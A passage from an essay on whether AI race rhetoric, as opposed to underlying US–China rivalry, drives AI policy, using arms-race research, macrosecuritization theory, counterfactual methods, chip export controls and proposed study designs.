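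Rivalry may also explain some of the remaining 13 points. The list records only whether two states are rivals, not how hostile they are, so it puts the United States and Mexico in the 1830s in the same category as the United States and Cuba in the 1960s. If more hostile rivals are more likely to arm, part of the apparent effect of arming is still the effect of hostility. A noisy index of rivalry causes the same problem in a study of AI rhetoric. Even a large effect of arms races would explain few wars, because 180 of the 200 wars were not preceded by a mutual build-up.

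Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, found a different flaw in the older studies: they examined only disputes, in which deterrence has already failed. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals arm against each other and 100 pairs don't. The first group has 10 disputes, of which 3 become wars, and the second has 40 disputes, of which 6 become wars. A study of disputes would report that arming doubles the risk of war, from 15% to 30%. But the pairs that armed had half as many wars, because they had only a quarter as many disputes.

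To test for this, Gibler and colleagues identified arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 without looking at whether disputes followed. To allow for the chance that hostility caused both the arms races and the conflicts, they also used a selection model, which estimates separately what leads to a dispute and what turns a dispute into a war. They found no sign of deterrence, as arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars.

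*Just Part of the Game?* (2011), by Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl, compared arms races inside and outside rivalries, and early and late in a rivalry, from 1816 to 2000. Arms races were concentrated among established rivals. Part of the original link between arms races and war survived, but only in long-running rivalries. In the terms of the AI dispute, an arms race acts more as an amplifier than as an independent cause.

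Taking rivalry into account can even reverse a finding. *War and rivalry among great powers* jointly models how great powers become rivals and how rivals come to fight. Once the model accounts for how sharing a border and being equally strong affect who becomes a rival, both factors reduce the chance of war between great powers that are already rivals, although they seem likely to increase it.

Studying whether race rhetoric leads to racing in AI closely resembles studying whether arms races lead to war. Researchers face the same confounder and the same temptation to study only the dramatic cases, and they also need to measure rivalry before the event. Wallace's 82% fell to about a quarter as the data and definitions improved, and the first strong correlations between AI rhetoric and AI policy may likewise shrink without disappearing.

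The parallel fails in two ways. A war with 1,000 deaths is much easier to recognise than a policy that is more secretive than it would otherwise have been. Speeches also cost far less than weapons, so rhetoric can change for reasons that have little to do with rivalry, such as an election. That should make the effect of rhetoric easier to isolate than the effect of arms. Motives are hard to establish in both fields. Nioutsikos, writing about Greece and Turkey, argues that two states building up their forces at once are in an arms race only if they have the right motives, which the data rarely capture. Likewise, two governments can both spend heavily on AI without either reacting to the other.

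### When the danger is to everyone

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, studied a related failure. He asked why states, which go to extraordinary lengths against threats to themselves, keep failing to do as much against threats to all humanity. Scholars call such efforts macrosecuritization, meaning securitization on behalf of something larger than a state.

According to the abstract of Sears's dissertation, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, great-power rivalry is the main reason states fail to act together against a shared danger. No world government can act for humanity, so success depends on agreement among the great powers. They choose between a narrative in which the technology endangers everybody and one in which the rival endangers the nation. When the second prevails, fear of the other state outweighs fear of the shared danger.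 Sears named three conditions that determine which narrative prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence domestic groups with a security message have over their audiences, and what leaders believe about the threat.

Sears studied the attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the biological weapons talks from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. The atomic case illustrates the theory. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to own or control all dangerous atomic activity. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was running, and no country could veto punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

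Both sides of the dispute over AI rhetoric could cite Sears's theory in support. Rivalry is its central dynamic, but rivalry does harm when a national security narrative prevails, and two of the theory's three conditions concern persuasion and belief. If Sears is right, rhetoric partly mediates the effects of rivalry and partly amplifies them, and the groups that promote it have some independent influence.

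One objection is that the theory is nearly circular. Saying that governments put the nation before humanity because the national narrative prevailed explains little unless researchers can identify the prevailing narrative before seeing the policy. With three main cases, it is also hard to tell which of the theory's three conditions mattered.

The biological weapons case is hard to classify. In the middle of the Cold War, rivals agreed to ban a whole class of weapons, which looks like a success and counts against the claim that rivalry prevents agreement. Soviet cheating makes it look like a failure. But the United States had disarmed before the convention and stayed disarmed, so the rivalry did not affect both sides in the same way. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a clearer success from the same period. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed it.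 It helped that industry could replace the ozone-depleting chemicals at a bearable cost.

Cooperation can also fail when there is little rivalry. In July 1997, when relations among the great powers were about as good as they have ever been, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that would harm the American economy or set no targets for developing countries. The United States and Russia cut their nuclear arsenals deeply in the 1990s, but they, Britain, France and China all kept nuclear weapons.

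*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears, explains the bomb's survival with less reliance on rivalry. According to the author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, people disagreed at first about whether nuclear weapons threatened humanity. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time the danger was widely accepted, governments had built their security around the bomb and found it hard to remove. Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer, so each generation enjoys the benefit and passes most of the risk to later ones. On this account, the early years of a technology matter most, and a government might keep a dangerous AI system for its benefits even if it had no rival.

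Other scholars look for the obstacle in how people think. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that nuclear powers resist disarmament partly because of ontological security, the need for a stable sense of who they are. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, connect the failures over nuclear weapons and climate change to ideas about time, since calling a threat existential means asking people to imagine that humanity's time could run out. They also criticize existing explanations as ad hoc, but their own would need testing against a success, such as the ozone treaty, to avoid the same criticism.

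In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) question Sears's earlier proposal to make humanity's survival the aim of security policy. They warn that a powerful state could pursue its own interests in humanity's name, and that planetary emergency measures could erode ordinary politics. Their objection is mainly moral, but it also suggests why appeals to humanity fail to persuade a rival. Baruch told the United Nations it faced a choice between "the quick and the dead", but Soviet officials saw his plan as a way to keep the American monopoly on the bomb for as long as possible. A researcher who classified Baruch's speech as about humanity's security and the Soviet statements as about national security would record how each side described itself, but miss that the two governments were also arguing about who would have the bomb before any agreement took effect.

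## Building counterfactuals and deciding what evidence would settle them

None of the earlier technology disputes combined a commercial technology with a military rival, so they can't show what American AI policy would have been with less race rhetoric. To work that out, a researcher has to write a counterfactual, a reasoned account of what would have happened if one factor had been different.

Fearon (1991) argued in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that causal claims cannot avoid counterfactuals, though many historians distrust them, partly because people tend to imagine whichever past suits their politics. Someone who says that a warning caused a policy can imagine the same situation without the warning, or compare it with real situations that had none. That comparison assumes that if those situations had included a warning, the policy's other causes would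 have stayed the same, which is itself a counterfactual.

### Rules for changing the past

Tetlock and Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996) proposed rules for telling good counterfactuals from bad ones. Lebow's *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (2000) and Levy's *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015) revised and extended them. Most of the rules fit into four steps.

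The researcher starts by changing as little of history as possible. Levy's example is the claim that the United States would not have invaded Iraq in 2003 under President Al Gore. Changing a few disputed ballots in Florida would have put Gore in office. Fearon expected single decisions to be easier to alter with small changes than large forces such as nationalism. A decision in which officials seriously considered another option and narrowly rejected it is a particularly good candidate.

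Next, the researcher keeps everything else consistent with the change, a requirement that philosophers call cotenability. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, and suggested that inventors would have developed the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that people who could build cars could also have built railways. In Lebow's example, Richard Nixon could have faced the Cuban missile crisis as president only if he had won the 1960 election. But he would then probably have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, which would have removed Fidel Castro and prevented the crisis.

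The researcher then states the connecting principles, the general claims that link the change to the result. In the dispute over AI, one such principle might be that officials ask for more money when they hear that China is ahead. Finally, those principles should imply something the researcher can check in the real world. If this principle is right, officials who missed the warning should have asked for less money than similar officials who heard it.

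Even a careful counterfactual can fail if later events would have brought history back to its old course. Levy (2008), in *Counterfactuals and Case Studies*, called such later events redirecting counterfactuals. After a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 led to a wider war, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy said Pleikus were like streetcars, because another would soon come along. Similarly, if a particular warning about China had never been made, another may soon have had the same effect.

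Lebow thinks some of the usual requirements for counterfactuals are too strict. Political scientists have no laws that they all accept, so they can't insist on deriving every counterfactual from one. Lebow also doubts that anyone can change only one thing, and compares history to a mattress in which cutting one spring shifts the others. In the AI debate, the two sides accept different connecting principles, so a counterfactual alone will rarely persuade either side. It can still show which principle they disagree about and what evidence would bear on it.

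The two main explanations make different predictions about three possible changes.

| Change | If rivalry is the main cause | If rhetoric is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| No National Security Commission on AI before October 2022 | Broad chip controls at about the same time | Narrower controls, later controls or none |
| A 2025 Action Plan with the same policies but no race language | The same Chinese reaction; talks in 2026 | Easier arguments for safety rules in Beijing; earlier talks |
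| American race rhetoric aimed at France | Little military spending, secrecy or export control | Much the same measures as against China |

### No commission before the chip controls

A small change would have prevented the commission. Congress created it through a clause in the 2018 defence bill, and negotiators could have dropped that clause, as they drop many others.

Without the commission, most of the people involved would still have been available. Jason Matheny had run a research agency for the intelligence services and later founded CSET, so he might well have reached the White House anyway. Eric Schmidt would still have sat on his Pentagon advisory board and could have warned about China from there. But he would have had no commission work to continue through the Special Competitive Studies Project, and Jake Sullivan would probably have given his September 2022 speech to another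 audience.

It is more useful to study how broad the controls would have been than whether there would have been any. Alan Estevez, who took charge of export controls at the Commerce Department in spring 2022, recalls in *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* that Matheny and Tarun Chhabra of the White House approached him soon afterwards. The article also says that the White House wanted to restrict more items than the Commerce Department did. Officials therefore had a narrower rule to consider, which a researcher can use as the counterfactual. If the White House list grew out of the commission's work, the controls would probably have been narrower without that work.

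The published justification is little help, because the government could have given the same reasons if the commission had never existed. The Federal Register (2022) notice cites weapons of mass destruction, China's military modernisation and human rights abuses.

It is less clear when the controls would have come. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) asked why the administration had acted alone instead of taking longer to bring allies along. JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China* reports Estevez's answer that national security required acting then, although talks with the Netherlands and Japan were continuing. With less pressure from the White House, the Commerce Department might have waited for those talks, which would have pushed the controls into 2023. Anything beyond that is guesswork, because ChatGPT had come out by then and might have alarmed officials enough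 to make a delayed rule at least as broad as the real one.

Even if we were confident about what would have happened without the commission, we would not have isolated the effect of its rhetoric, because removing the commission also removes its staff, contacts and technical advice. A better comparison would keep the commission and its recommendations but take the warnings about China out of its reports. This version has its own cotenability problem. The threat from China seems to have been part of Schmidt's case for creating the commission, so the commission might not have existed without it.

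### An Action Plan without race language

The smallest counterfactual would change only the Action Plan's cover and opening sentence, which would leave a lot of race rhetoric in place. Trump launched the plan at an event called "Winning the AI Race", and the January 2025 order that commissioned it already referred to American dominance in AI. Removing the language from the whole administration would require imagining different advisers or a different president, who might also have chosen different policies. Both options fit the historian Paul Schroeder's complaint, which Levy quotes, that a minor counterfactual changes too little and a major one too much.

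Because the policies stay the same by assumption, the edit could only have affected what happened after publication. It could hardly have changed China's own plan, which appeared three days later and must have been drafted earlier. The slogan also doesn't seem to have ruled out concessions on chips. On 11 August, less than three weeks after the US plan came out, a reporter asked Trump about Nvidia's hope of selling China a downgraded version of its B300 chip, and he replied that he thought Jensen Huang was "coming to see me again about that", according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

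The edit is more likely to have mattered in Beijing. Researchers could check which parts of the plan Chinese officials and scholars quoted in the weeks after 23 July. If those officials and scholars mostly quoted the chapter on export controls, they would have had nearly as much to object to in the edited version. If they mostly quoted the opening line, critics of race rhetoric would have a stronger case.

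Getting from there to earlier talks is much harder. Chinese advocates of safety rules would have had to win an argument they otherwise lost, Beijing to propose talks, Washington to accept, and no new trade dispute to get in the way. If each step had a 60% chance given the steps before it, the whole sequence would have only a 13% chance (0.6⁴). Lebow warns against the opposite mistake of concluding that history had to happen as it did. Any detailed alternative is improbable, but there may be many, and other sequences could also have led to earlier talks.

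### The same rhetoric aimed at an ally

American officials would talk about France the way they talk about China only if France changed a great deal. It would need AI models close to the best American ones, and the officials would need some reason to fear what the French might do with them. France would then hardly be an ally. If officials gave the same speeches about France as it is now, the speeches would sound absurd, and their failure would show only that audiences reject absurd warnings.

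The Extinct blog post *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule* suggests that historians who make the smallest possible change avoid "non-modular" systems, where altering one part alters how the others work. An alliance and the way its members talk about each other seem to form such a system.

Levy calls scenarios that couldn't realistically have come about "miracle" counterfactuals. They can't establish what caused a historical event, but they can show what a theory implies. Someone who thinks rhetoric alone causes racing has to predict that the same speeches about France would lead to an American build-up against it, or concede that rhetoric only amplifies rivalry. If only rivalry matters, the speeches should change nothing. The American alarm about Japanese chips in the 1980s fits neither prediction well, because it probably contributed to some new measures, but they were modest.

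A more realistic test would follow one pair of countries as their rivalry ended. Ruzicka mentions France and Germany, whose relationship may once have involved securitizing moves but no longer does. The years of transition would be the most useful to study. In August 1954, after opponents had warned about German soldiers, the French parliament rejected a treaty to create a European army. The warnings may have helped to defeat the treaty, but West Germany still joined NATO the following May, with French consent, and began to rearm. France had been under German occupation only ten years before, however, so even this case provides little evidence about warnings against a country that has long been friendly.

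### Putting a number on attribution

Suppose a researcher finds that a military build-up followed in eight of ten cases with a lot of security rhetoric and in five of ten cases with little.

The exceptions don't refute a causal claim. Sekhon makes this point about a dispute over whether foreign threats cause revolutions. The evidence in that dispute counts against the claim that threats always cause revolutions, but it supports the claim that they make revolutions more likely. Here the two rates to compare are 80% and 50%.

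If the high-rhetoric cases would have had the same rate as the others without the rhetoric, five of the ten would have had a build-up anyway. At least three of the eight build-ups therefore needed the rhetoric, in the sense that they would not have happened without it. As a share of the build-ups, that is

(0.8 − 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.375, or 37.5%

This is a minimum because rhetoric might also have prevented some build-ups, for example by provoking a peace movement. Suppose the two high-rhetoric cases without a build-up were among the five that would have had one without the rhetoric. Then only three of the eight build-ups would have happened anyway, and the other five, or 62.5%, would not have happened without it. If rhetoric never prevents a build-up, the share is exactly 37.5%.

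The calculation depends on rhetoric having been independent of rivalry, as it would be if assigned by coin toss. Suppose instead that a build-up follows every intense rivalry and no mild one, regardless of the rhetoric.

| | Build-ups, high rhetoric | Build-ups, low rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| Intense rivalry | 8 of 8 | 5 of 5 |
| Mild rivalry | 0 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
| All cases | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

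The totals are the same as before, but all of the build-ups would have happened without the rhetoric. It is also possible to underestimate the rhetoric's effect. If lobbyists spread alarm mostly where the rivalry is too mild to win them contracts, perhaps only two of the ten high-rhetoric cases would have had a build-up anyway. In that case, at least six of the eight build-ups, or 75%, would not have happened without the rhetoric.

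So the result depends on how many of the high-rhetoric cases would have had a build-up without the rhetoric. The two sides disagree about that number, and each has to give an estimate to use the formula, though the formula doesn't settle which estimate is right.

Twenty cases is also a very small sample. If rhetoric made no difference and the 13 build-ups were scattered at random, the high-rhetoric group would contain eight or more of them about 17% of the time. The shares for rhetoric and rivalry can add up to more than 100%, because a build-up may need both and so count towards each share. A figure of 37.5% for rhetoric would therefore not mean that rivalry's share was 62.5%.

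Researchers can also put numbers on a counterfactual by asking how much a different past would change experts' beliefs. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, interviewed 15 specialists, sorted American opinion on China into four schools, and estimated how four different pasts would change each school's forecasts. If the United States had pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defences, the most worried school's estimate of the chance that China would lash out militarily within ten years would have fallen only from 39% to 32%. None of the four pasts changed a forecast from likely to unlikely.

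This might mean that the supposed turning points in the relationship mattered little. But the researchers acknowledge that the probabilities were their own guesses at what each school would say. Beliefs about a different past can also be wrong, and the researchers tested only policy changes. Researchers could repeat the exercise with changes in language, such as an Action Plan without its opening line, and ask the experts for their own numbers.

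### Studies that could decide the matter

Five kinds of evidence would do more than further argument, especially if researchers said in advance which results would count for each side.

| Evidence | Result that would favour rhetoric | Result that would favour rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Archives and memoirs | Officials widened a rule or raised a budget after hearing a warning, and gave it as their reason | The final version was already in papers written before the warning |
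| Large collections of dated texts | Rhetoric rises while rivalry is steady, and tougher policy follows | Both follow Chinese actions or intelligence about them |
| Changes of speaker unrelated to China | Policy changes when the language does | Policy stays on course |
| Wording experiments with officials | Race language leads them to choose tougher measures | They choose the same measures either way |
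| War games with assigned framing | Fewer agreements after a briefing about a race | As many agreements either way |

The public can start requesting Biden's presidential papers in 2030, but some categories may stay closed until 2037, and classified papers could take longer. The security commission's records are easier to get because a federal judge ruled in 2019 that freedom of information law applied to it.

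Interviews can start now, but people who know how a decision turned out tend to think it was inevitable. The wording of a question also affects the answer. Lebow describes an experiment in which experts said when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable and when every more violent outcome became impossible. Logically the two dates should match, but the experts gave a later date when asked about violence. Someone interviewing Estevez or Matheny should therefore ask both when broad chip controls became certain and when a narrower rule stopped being possible.

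Large text collections can cover every hearing, speech and budget document week by week, which would show the order of events much better than yearly totals. They can't show why the rhetoric changed, so they would be most useful when combined with changes of speaker. Levy cites a study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken that compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders, because whether an attempt succeeds is largely luck. The deaths affected both political institutions and the likelihood of war. For AI, a researcher might look for committee chairs who died or fell ill and whose successors talked about China differently.

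A new speechwriter would be a cleaner test of rhetoric than a new chair, who usually has new policies as well as new language. When only the speechwriter changes, the official and the budget stay the same. The best evidence would come from an agency where a speechwriter left for personal reasons, references to a race disappeared from its testimony, and legislators then decided on much the same request as the year before.

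To test the effect of wording, researchers could give officials a memo on Chinese AI, add race language to half the copies, and ask them to choose between a broad export rule and a narrow one. Finding enough officials would be difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in support for the broad rule, the experiment would need almost 400 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% would take about 90 in each, which researchers might be able to recruit from retired officials and congressional staff.

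War games can include things a memo leaves out, such as a rival who responds. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. The teams usually split into American and Chinese blocs, and the losing side often used force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. Agreements were hard to reach and players often cheated on them. The findings rely on three facilitators' recollections, and the game is set up to resemble a race, so the findings can't show what race language adds.

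The same game could test that if a coin toss decided whether each session opened with a briefing about a race or a plainer account of the same facts. Players in a session influence one another, so each session counts as one observation, however many people take part. Even with another 43 sessions, the test would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a drop from 70% to 30% in the share of sessions that reach an agreement.

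Researchers could also make some counterfactuals testable by writing them down early. Levy notes that predictions made today become counterfactuals later. Before the next American AI strategy comes out, forecasters could predict China's response twice, once for a text that opens by describing a race and once for a text that doesn't. After publication, researchers could test the prediction that matched the actual text. After several such documents, they could use the forecasters' record to judge how far to trust the predictions about the unpublished versions.
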